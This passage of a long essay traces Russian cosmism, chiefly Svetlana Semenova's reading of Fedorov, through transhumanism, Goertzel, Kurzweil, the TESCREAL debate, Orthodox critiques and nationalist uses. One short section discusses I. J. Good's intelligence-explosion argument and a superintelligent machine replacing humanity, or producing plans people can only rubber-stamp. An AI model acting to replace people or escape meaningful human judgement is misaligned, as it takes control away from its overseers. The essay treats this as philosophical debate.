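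Itskov's clearest tie is to the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had already predicted a technological singularity for 2045 and spoke at the initiative's 2013 congress in New York. The steps in Itskov's plan draw more on robotics and Western writing about copying minds than on Fedorov.

In the title of *The Project of "Cybernetic Immortality" and the Transformation of Human Nature*, Demin asks whether such plans would remove only the biology from human beings or their humanity as well. Full-organness requires a living body, which gives Semenova a reason to reject the avatars. But her hope of resurrecting people from memory assumes, as Itskov does, that a person can survive for a time as information. She wanted people to return from that state to a body, while Itskov's plan is for them to leave the living body behind.

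### Goertzel's cosmism and the TESCREAL debate

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel adopted the cosmist name. *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010) credits the word to Tsiolkovsky and the other Russian cosmists, so here the influence is documented, at least for the name. The book includes ten "Cosmist convictions" that Goertzel drew up with the writer Giulio Prisco. The two expect humans to merge with technology, build sentient machines and upload their minds. They think intelligent life will then become the main factor in the evolution of the cosmos and steer it along an intended path. They also expect science to eventually bring back the dead by "copying them to the future".

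This is closer to Semenova than anything in Huxley. But Goertzel's leading values are joy, growth and choice, and his cosmism has no place for a debt to one's parents. He treats resurrection as one of the wonders that advanced beings will be able to perform, whereas for Fedorov it is the reason to acquire that power. If choice matters most, resurrection also raises the question of whether the dead person would have wanted to be copied.

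A recent political argument also concerns Goertzel's version of cosmism. In 2024 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres published a paper on what they call the TESCREAL bundle of transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements descend from twentieth-century eugenics in Britain and America, and that their utopian hopes drive the race to build artificial general intelligence. By cosmism they mean the modern kind, so the paper is not about Semenova.

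The sociologist James Hughes, a leading transhumanist, and Eli Sennesh had already answered an earlier version of the charge in 2023. They complained that using the label treats people with opposed politics as a single conspiracy. They are right that the politics vary, and Krasnikov also finds many currents within transhumanism, especially left-wing ones.

The charge of descent from eugenics fits Huxley much better than Fedorov. In his essay, Huxley calls for "quality of people, not mere quantity", and he became president of Britain's Eugenics Society two years after it appeared. Fedorov's ideas come from Orthodox Christianity and from the duties of children to parents, and his project requires bringing everyone back, which leaves little room for sorting people by quality. But anyone who defends Russian cosmism as a whole against Gebru and Torres has to explain Tsiolkovsky's plans for imperfect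 creatures.

### Kurzweil's father and Semenova's computers

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil divides the history of the universe into six epochs, each with its own way of storing and processing information: physics and chemistry, biology, brains, technology, the merger of technology with human intelligence, and finally an epoch in which the universe "wakes up". In this last epoch, intelligence spreads from the Earth and turns matter and energy into a medium for computation. The Russian playwright Sukhovo-Kobylin also had humanity spread through the cosmos in stages, but Kurzweil's scheme can be explained without his influence, since Kurzweil builds it on the growth curves of computing.

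Kurzweil forecasts the singularity from the exponential improvement of information technology, whereas Fedorov saw the future as a task that people could fail to carry out. They also view matter differently. Gacheva says that cosmists treat nature as another subject in a relationship rather than as an object, and contrasts this with seeing the cosmos as a store of raw materials. Converting a planet into a computer seems much closer to the second view.

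Yet Kurzweil is also trying to bring back his father, a project Fedorov would have recognised. His father, a musician, died in 1970, and Kurzweil kept his papers. He and his helpers used them to make a chatbot that answers questions with sentences his father had written, and he hopes that later technology will produce a far more complete likeness. Kurzweil is using the best tools he can find, but his motive is private love for his own father, whereas Fedorov wanted all the sons to bring back all the fathers.

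According to Filosofia, Semenova thought that all the workings of civilisation prepare the way for resurrection, though that is not their purpose. She saw computing as a stage in this process because restoring whole human beings would take an immense amount of information, which computers can hold.

By a rough estimate, a record of everyone ever born would take about seven trillion terabytes. A human brain has something like 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. If recording the strength of each takes about 5 bits, one brain would take about 60 terabytes, and demographers estimate that a little under 120 billion people have ever been born. The total is a minimum, since it leaves out which cells the synapses connect and everything else about the body.

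The figure is enormous but finite, and storage keeps getting cheaper. The harder problem is that nobody made the recordings. A computer can keep information about the dead only if some trace of it survives, and most people who have ever lived left no letter, photograph or name. Kurzweil's chatbot depended on boxes of documents. For the peasant of 1850, Semenova would instead have to rely on something like Maneev's bio-field.

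### Who holds the steering wheel

The positions differ most over who, or what, is supposed to be in charge.

| | Who directs the change | Body or software | The dead | Duty or choice | One project or many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semenova | humanity, by reason and moral feeling | a living body that makes its own organs | everyone returns | duty | one |
| Huxley | humanity, whether it wishes to or not | the human body and mind, better developed | no return | duty to oneself and others | a shared task with many individual paths |
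| 2045 Initiative | people, through engineering | artificial bodies, then an artificial brain | no general return | choice | one programme for those who join |
| Goertzel | humans merging with machines | both, with minds free to leave the body | copied into the future | choice | many |
| Kurzweil | human and machine intelligence combined | increasingly software | likenesses made from surviving records | choice | many |

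Singularitarians usually rely on an argument that the British mathematician I. J. Good made in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could design an even better machine, which could do the same. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

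Semenova's first two premises allow this outcome. If evolution tends toward mind and human beings are only an intermediate stage, the next stage could well be a machine more intelligent than any human. A singularitarian can accept both premises and conclude that people should build the machine and step aside.

Semenova's definition rules this out because it requires humanity to direct evolution. She could still allow intelligent machines as instruments, much as Muravyov allowed laboratories, provided that people choose the goals. It is unclear how long that arrangement would last. If a machine produced a plan to redesign the human liver in a billion steps, and no doctor could follow more than a few thousand of them, doctors could approve or refuse the plan without being able to judge it. Gacheva's regulators have to understand before they intervene, so these doctors would not be regulating,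 even if every patient recovered.

A machine that replaced humanity altogether would also not owe the debt to parents on which the Common Task depends, because it would have makers rather than parents. It might choose to resurrect its makers' ancestors out of kindness or curiosity, but under Fedorov's argument it would have no duty to do so.

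## The idea in Russian debate

Semenova's edition of Fedorov appeared in 1982 in Philosophical Heritage, a respected series that had already published Plato and Kant for Soviet readers. Tumarkina (2020), in *Russian Cosmism in the Interpretation of Modern Western Philosophy*, credits the edition jointly to Semenova and Arseny Gulyga, a historian of German philosophy.

The attacks began almost at once. In *Voprosy filosofii*, the country's main philosophy journal, the historian of biology Semyon Mikulinsky asked in the title of his review whether this was the way to treat the heritage. Nikolai Gavryushin, a historian of Russian thought, published a hostile article under a pseudonym. Official atheism probably doesn't explain all of this hostility, even though a book about raising the dead was an odd thing for a Soviet state publisher to print. Gavryushin later taught at the Moscow Theological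 Academy, and in 1993, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, he asked in print whether Russian cosmism had ever existed.

Under perestroika, Gorbachev's reforms of the late 1980s, Semenova could speak openly about Fedorov. She began her seminar in 1987 and published her book on him in 1990. Filosofia describes her style as closer to a sermon than to academic prose, which probably helped her find an audience. Tumarkina quotes the German historian Michael Hagemeister, who in 1998 attributed cosmism's popularity to a growing sense of crisis and the wish for a theory that put human beings at the centre of a rational world. Official Marxism, which had offered such a theory, was collapsing.

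The Fedorov Museum-Library opened in Moscow in 1993, inside a public library. The combination suits Fedorov, who was a librarian and thought of the museum as a place where the living gather what remains of the dead, as a first step towards bringing them back to life.

Gacheva has continued her mother's work. The two compiled *N. F. Fedorov: pro et contra*, a two-book anthology that runs from Tolstoy and Dostoevsky to present-day scholars and includes Fedorov's opponents. Gacheva's 2019 book on the cosmists came out with public subsidy, in a popular science series of the state-funded Russian Foundation for Basic Research, though the subject had caused a scandal less than four decades earlier.

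### Vernadsky's separate fame

Vernadsky's reputation has never depended on the cosmists, so it would be a mistake to credit Semenova with the Russian enthusiasm for the noosphere. He was a member of the Academy of Sciences, and Moscow had a metro station named after him by 1963, nine years before she discovered Fedorov. In June 2023 the Institute of Philosophy in Moscow held a round table for the 160th anniversary of his birth, which led to the collective volume *С заботой о планете* (With Care for the Planet, 2024). The Russian Geographical Society also devoted a volume to him, *Ноосферная концепция В. И. Вернадского после глобализма* (Vernadsky's Concept of the Noosphere after Globalism, 2024).

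Books like these are evidence that scientists and philosophers still read Vernadsky, but not that anybody accepts active evolution. Semenova added the link from Vernadsky back to Fedorov, and a reader can accept the idea of the noosphere without accepting that link.

### Moiseev's coevolution

The mathematician Nikita Moiseev (1917–2000) took much from both men but reached a different conclusion. He worked on optimal control, the mathematics of steering a system towards a goal, and in the 1980s he led the Soviet computer modelling of nuclear winter. His idea of coevolution is that humanity and the biosphere should develop together, with human activity kept within limits the biosphere can bear. He called the rule against crossing those limits the ecological imperative.

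Moiseev counted Fedorov among the sources of this idea, and both men thought that people could no longer leave their relations with nature to chance. Coevolution and the regulation of nature are different tasks, though, and the difference can be explained in terms of control theory. *The concept of Russian cosmism by S. G. Semenova*, in which Alexandrov criticizes Semenova's genealogy of cosmism, draws on Moiseev's booklet *Models of Ecology and Evolution* (1983).

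Let *x* be the state of the biosphere and *u* what people do to it, so that next year's state is *f*(*x*, *u*). A regulator looks for the *u* that will bring the biosphere to a desired state *x\**. In coevolution there is no target state, and people may choose any *u* that keeps the biosphere within *K*, the set of states in which they can go on living.

After the famine of 1891, for example, Fedorov was enthusiastic about American attempts to produce rain with explosives, and he wanted armies to use their guns for the same purpose. He saw drought as an enemy to defeat. Someone following Moiseev would first ask how far people could alter a region's rainfall before forests, rivers and soils elsewhere began to fail. If even small changes would cause such damage, farmers would have to adapt to the drought.

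With present knowledge, the two positions may lead to much the same conduct, because Gacheva's regulators must also understand the whole before they intervene in it. The positions would differ more as knowledge grew. A regulator who understood the climate would take charge of it, whereas Moiseev's rule would give no reason to do so if the climate was already tolerable. They differ even more over the body. Coevolution gives no reason to oppose death, because people who die at eighty do the biosphere no harm. Moiseev's readers could therefore accept much of what cosmists said about responsibility for the planet without accepting the resurrection of the dead.

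### Is cosmism an alternative to the West?

Ogurtsov called the belief that cosmism is uniquely Russian a prejudice. As Rozin quotes him, he also rejected the more politically important belief that cosmism is an alternative to every foreign ideology, whether of the consumer society or the post-industrial one. He found both beliefs firmly established in post-Soviet thinking.

Tumarkina, who admires Fedorov, supplies some of the best evidence for Ogurtsov. To show that European readers were ready for Fedorov, she collects Western passages that resemble his writing. In one, Bergson describes the whole of humanity, in space and time, as a single immense army able to overcome many obstacles, perhaps even death. This is very close to Fedorov's Common Task. Bergson wrote it in 1907, and Tumarkina mentions no debt to Fedorov, which suggests that hostility to death does not divide Russia from the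 West.

Semenova's position was more moderate than the one Ogurtsov attacked, though it left room for that view. In her 1993 introduction, she thought it significant that cosmism had matured in Russia, the country that produced the theory of the biosphere and opened the way into space. But she ended by saying that cosmism has a meaning for all humanity.

Rozin sees an older idea in this. In an 1835 letter, the philosopher Pyotr Chaadaev promised that Russia would one day become the intellectual centre of Europe, and Dostoevsky credited the Russian people with a spiritual unity that Europe lacked. Rozin compares Semenova with two present-day ideologists, Alexander Dugin and Yuri Gromyko. In all these writers he finds a forecast, a leading or even saving role for Russia, and arguments that appeal to both science and faith. Gromyko co-wrote the 2019 book *Russia: Noah's Ark of Humanity*, which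 finds the basis for a new world ideology in Russia's imperial and socialist experience.

Gromyko's view only partly resembles Semenova's. His argument depends on Russia being the ark, whereas her definition of active evolution doesn't mention Russia and would be the same if Fedorov had come from another country.

### The Orthodox objection

Orthodox critics agree with Fedorov that the dead will rise, but not that human beings will raise them. The Church teaches that God will do this at the end of history, and that people receive resurrection as a gift. The émigré theologian Georges Florovsky complained in *Ways of Russian Theology* (1937) that Fedorov had put human technique where grace should be. The archpriest Konstantin Bufeev, whose 2014 book on creation and evolution Alexandrov cites, has a more basic objection, to the word "evolution" itself.

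In theologians' own account, people can exceed their limits through deification, a union with God in which a person shares divine qualities but remains human. The hieromonk Ioann (Bulyko) attributes this change to the Holy Spirit. It begins in baptism and continues in the Eucharist, and it requires no scientific intervention. The person contributes by freely deciding to follow Christ.

Semenova and others defended Fedorov's position as active Christianity. On this view God raises the dead through people, who serve as his instruments. Their best text is John 14:12, where Jesus, who has already raised Lazarus, promises that those who believe in him will do the works he has done and greater ones. Fedorov also treated prophecies of destruction as warnings. Jonah announced that Nineveh would fall, the inhabitants repented, and the city survived. By the same reasoning, a united humanity could avoid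 the catastrophe foretold in Revelation and pass into the Kingdom of God by its own work.

The story of Nineveh shows that people can avert a punishment by changing their ways, but not that they can perform a miracle. John 14:12 is stronger support, although Christians have usually taken the "greater works" to mean the spread of the gospel. Critics can answer with John 18:36, where Jesus says that his kingdom is not of this world. Alexandrov cites both verses from John.

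A cruder accusation is that Fedorov was practising necromancy and wanted to make corpses walk. Semenova had a good answer. Filosofia reports that she cited St Paul's promise of glorious bodies, which meant that nobody would come back as a revived corpse. This settles what kind of body the dead would have, but not who may give it to them.

Semenova gave her opponents their best argument when she wrote that the task would hold even if there were no God. If humanity would have the same work to do without God, it is hardly his instrument, and an Orthodox reader could reasonably conclude that her version made God optional. The objection applies less to Fedorov, who never proposed to manage without God, but he too thought the churches were too occupied with prayer and ritual.

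### Political uses

Political writers took up Fedorov long before Semenova did. In the late 1920s the Eurasianists, Russian émigrés who regarded Russia as a civilisation apart from Europe, began to mention him regularly in their newspaper. One of their ideologists, Dmitry Svyatopolk-Mirsky, wrote that for many of them *The Philosophy of the Common Task* had been the key to their own philosophy. Tumarkina presents this as part of the history of Fedorov's reputation abroad. The episode also shows that people who wanted a Russian path could find one in Fedorov without the idea of active evolution.

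Semenova originally aimed her case for the Common Task against divisions of this sort. As Filosofia sets it out, the world religions promise salvation only to their own believers, nationalism stops at the nation, and Marxism sets one class against another. Only death is everybody's enemy, so only a struggle against death can unite everybody. Epstein thinks this argument made her cosmism attractive after communism because it challenged both communists and nationalists. The argument is appealing, but a shared enemy doesn't guarantee a shared effort. During the Covid-19 pandemic, governments faced the same virus and still competed for vaccines.

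Epstein also notices a growing hostility to liberalism and the West in her later work. His example is *By the Paths of Cordial Thought* (2012), a book of sketches and extracts from her diary. He considers its targets, "bourgeois" hedonism and consumerism, rather primitive stereotypes. The change may be smaller than it looks, because in 1993 she had already ranked the freedom to try everything below the freedom to choose the good, and a consumer society is an obvious example of the lower kind. Her particular focus on the West does seem new, since she had earlier found this fault in humanity as a whole.

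Hagemeister went further and called the Common Task totalitarian, because nobody had the right to stay out of it. Tumarkina replies that Fedorov's model for society was the Trinity, a union of persons held together by inner feeling without outside compulsion. That is a fair account of what he hoped for, but it doesn't cover what a government should do with people who lack this feeling.

The most openly nationalist use of active evolution comes from Yuri Malyshev, an engineer and philosopher in St Petersburg who co-wrote the three-volume *Russian Cosmism as a Project* (2018) with three others. In a set of lecture slides, *Русский космизм как Замысел или Проект* (Russian Cosmism as a Design or Project, 2022), he offers cosmism as an ideology for the "Russian world", the supposed community of all who belong to Russian culture. He argues that Russians must carry out a project of their own or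 dissolve into someone else's. In his account, Russian cosmism would bring freedom and plenty to all and lead to the settlement of the universe. He ascribes a rival cosmism to the "collective" West, with mastery for a chosen few, slavery for the rest, and a world population cut to a "golden half-billion", but he names no Western document that proposes this.

Malyshev took a good deal from Semenova. His definition of cosmism includes her word "active-evolutionary", and half of the introduction to the 2018 work is about her view of cosmism. He also quotes her remark that no earlier ideal had called on literally everyone, including the dead and the unborn. Yet a few slides earlier he limits strategic cooperation to those whose project fits into the Russian one, or at least does not contradict it. In his account, outsiders who want a future may join, and Russians will save them while saving themselves.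 This conflicts with Semenova's remark, because if the task belongs to everyone, Russians have no special right to set the terms of entry.

His list of Russian cosmists begins with the eighteenth-century scientist Mikhail Lomonosov, whom he makes the founder in Fedorov's place, and extends to the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem, so it illustrates Ogurtsov's point well.

The Izborsky Club has more weight than the small group of enthusiasts Malyshev speaks for. Founded in 2012, it is a circle of conservative writers and politicians chaired by the novelist Alexander Prokhanov. The political scientist Juliette Faure has described how its members present cosmism as a national alternative to Western transhumanism. Prokhanov certainly knew of Semenova, because Malyshev and his colleagues include a piece he wrote in her memory among their appendices. But this tribute is weak evidence that the club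 learned its cosmism from her, especially as the Eurasianists had shown another route to cosmism.

Hordecki (2022), in *Potencjał ideologiczny kosmizmu rosyjskiego* (The Ideological Potential of Russian Cosmism), observes that interest in the cosmists is rising in Russia and connects this with the hope that their myths will motivate people. He adds that some writers use the cosmists' utopian idealism to support the belief that Russians have a unique relation to the universe, a belief Ogurtsov called a prejudice.

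### The 2025 papers on transhumanism

Three Russian papers from 2025 debate whether people should redesign human nature. None mentions active evolution or Semenova. The closest connection is Demin's book on Russian cosmism and transhumanism, which two of the writers cite for its views on humanism.

In *Humanism versus Transhumanism*, Lektorsky (2025) defends the older humanist ideal. He doubts that anyone knows what would count as an improved human being. Someone who sleeps less and runs faster is not obviously better, and how well a person thinks depends more on culture than on genes or neurons. He also argues that people who could not die would need no children, so the love of children would disappear. Courage and self-sacrifice would lose their point, and so would compassion, since nothing bad could happen to anyone.

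Lektorsky's argument is about digital immortality, but it also applies to Semenova's view. She could answer that her immortals would have plenty of occasion for love and effort while some of the dead had yet to be resurrected, but that answer would no longer work once everyone had been brought back.

Lektorsky also argues that when people believe an event is inevitable, they may act in ways that bring it about, which the philosopher Karl Popper called the Oedipus effect. He thinks forecasts that superintelligent machines will replace humanity work this way, presenting a project as a prediction. The same objection could be made to Semenova's "necessity" of a new stage in evolution. It applies less to Fedorov, who described his own plan as a project.

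Loskutov (2025), in *Transhumanism versus Humanism*, draws on Marx and Kant to reach a similar verdict. He argues that transhumanists treat living people as a means of producing the "posthuman", which breaks Kant's rule against treating people merely as means. He traces this attitude to capitalism, under which people learn to see themselves as things that can be upgraded and replaced. In his view, moderates who only want healthier human beings don't need transhumanism, because preventive and personalised medicine already belongs to humanism. The Kantian objection applies less to Fedorov, whose perfected humanity would include the people who had worked for it.

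The third paper, Gubanov and Cheremnykh's *Analysis of Some Critical Assessments of Transhumanism* (2025), defends a moderate transhumanism that would improve people without making them into another kind of being. The exchange is indirect, because Gubanov and Cheremnykh answer an earlier interview with Lektorsky, and Loskutov criticises a paper they published in 2023. He thinks they counted people who dream of uploading their minds as moderates.

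Their main argument is close to Semenova's. They argue that civilisation is heading for ruin because people are greedy, aggressive and selfish. They write that centuries of religion, art and schooling have failed to cure these faults, so the faults must lie in our biology and only changing it will remove them. They dismiss deification on the same grounds, arguing that the Orthodox Church long had state support, yet its people did not become godlike.

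The weak step is the inference from "education has failed" to "the cause is genetic". Murder rates differ more than tenfold between countries whose inhabitants have much the same genes, so institutions must account for a great deal. Gubanov and Cheremnykh partly admit this when they blame the present danger of world war on the policies of Western governments. If particular governments are at fault, different policies might remove the danger without any change to the human genome.

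Semenova wanted more than a cure for aggression, and their argument omits her main reason for changing the body, the debt to the dead. Ableev and Kuzminskaya were still recommending the cosmists in 2026.
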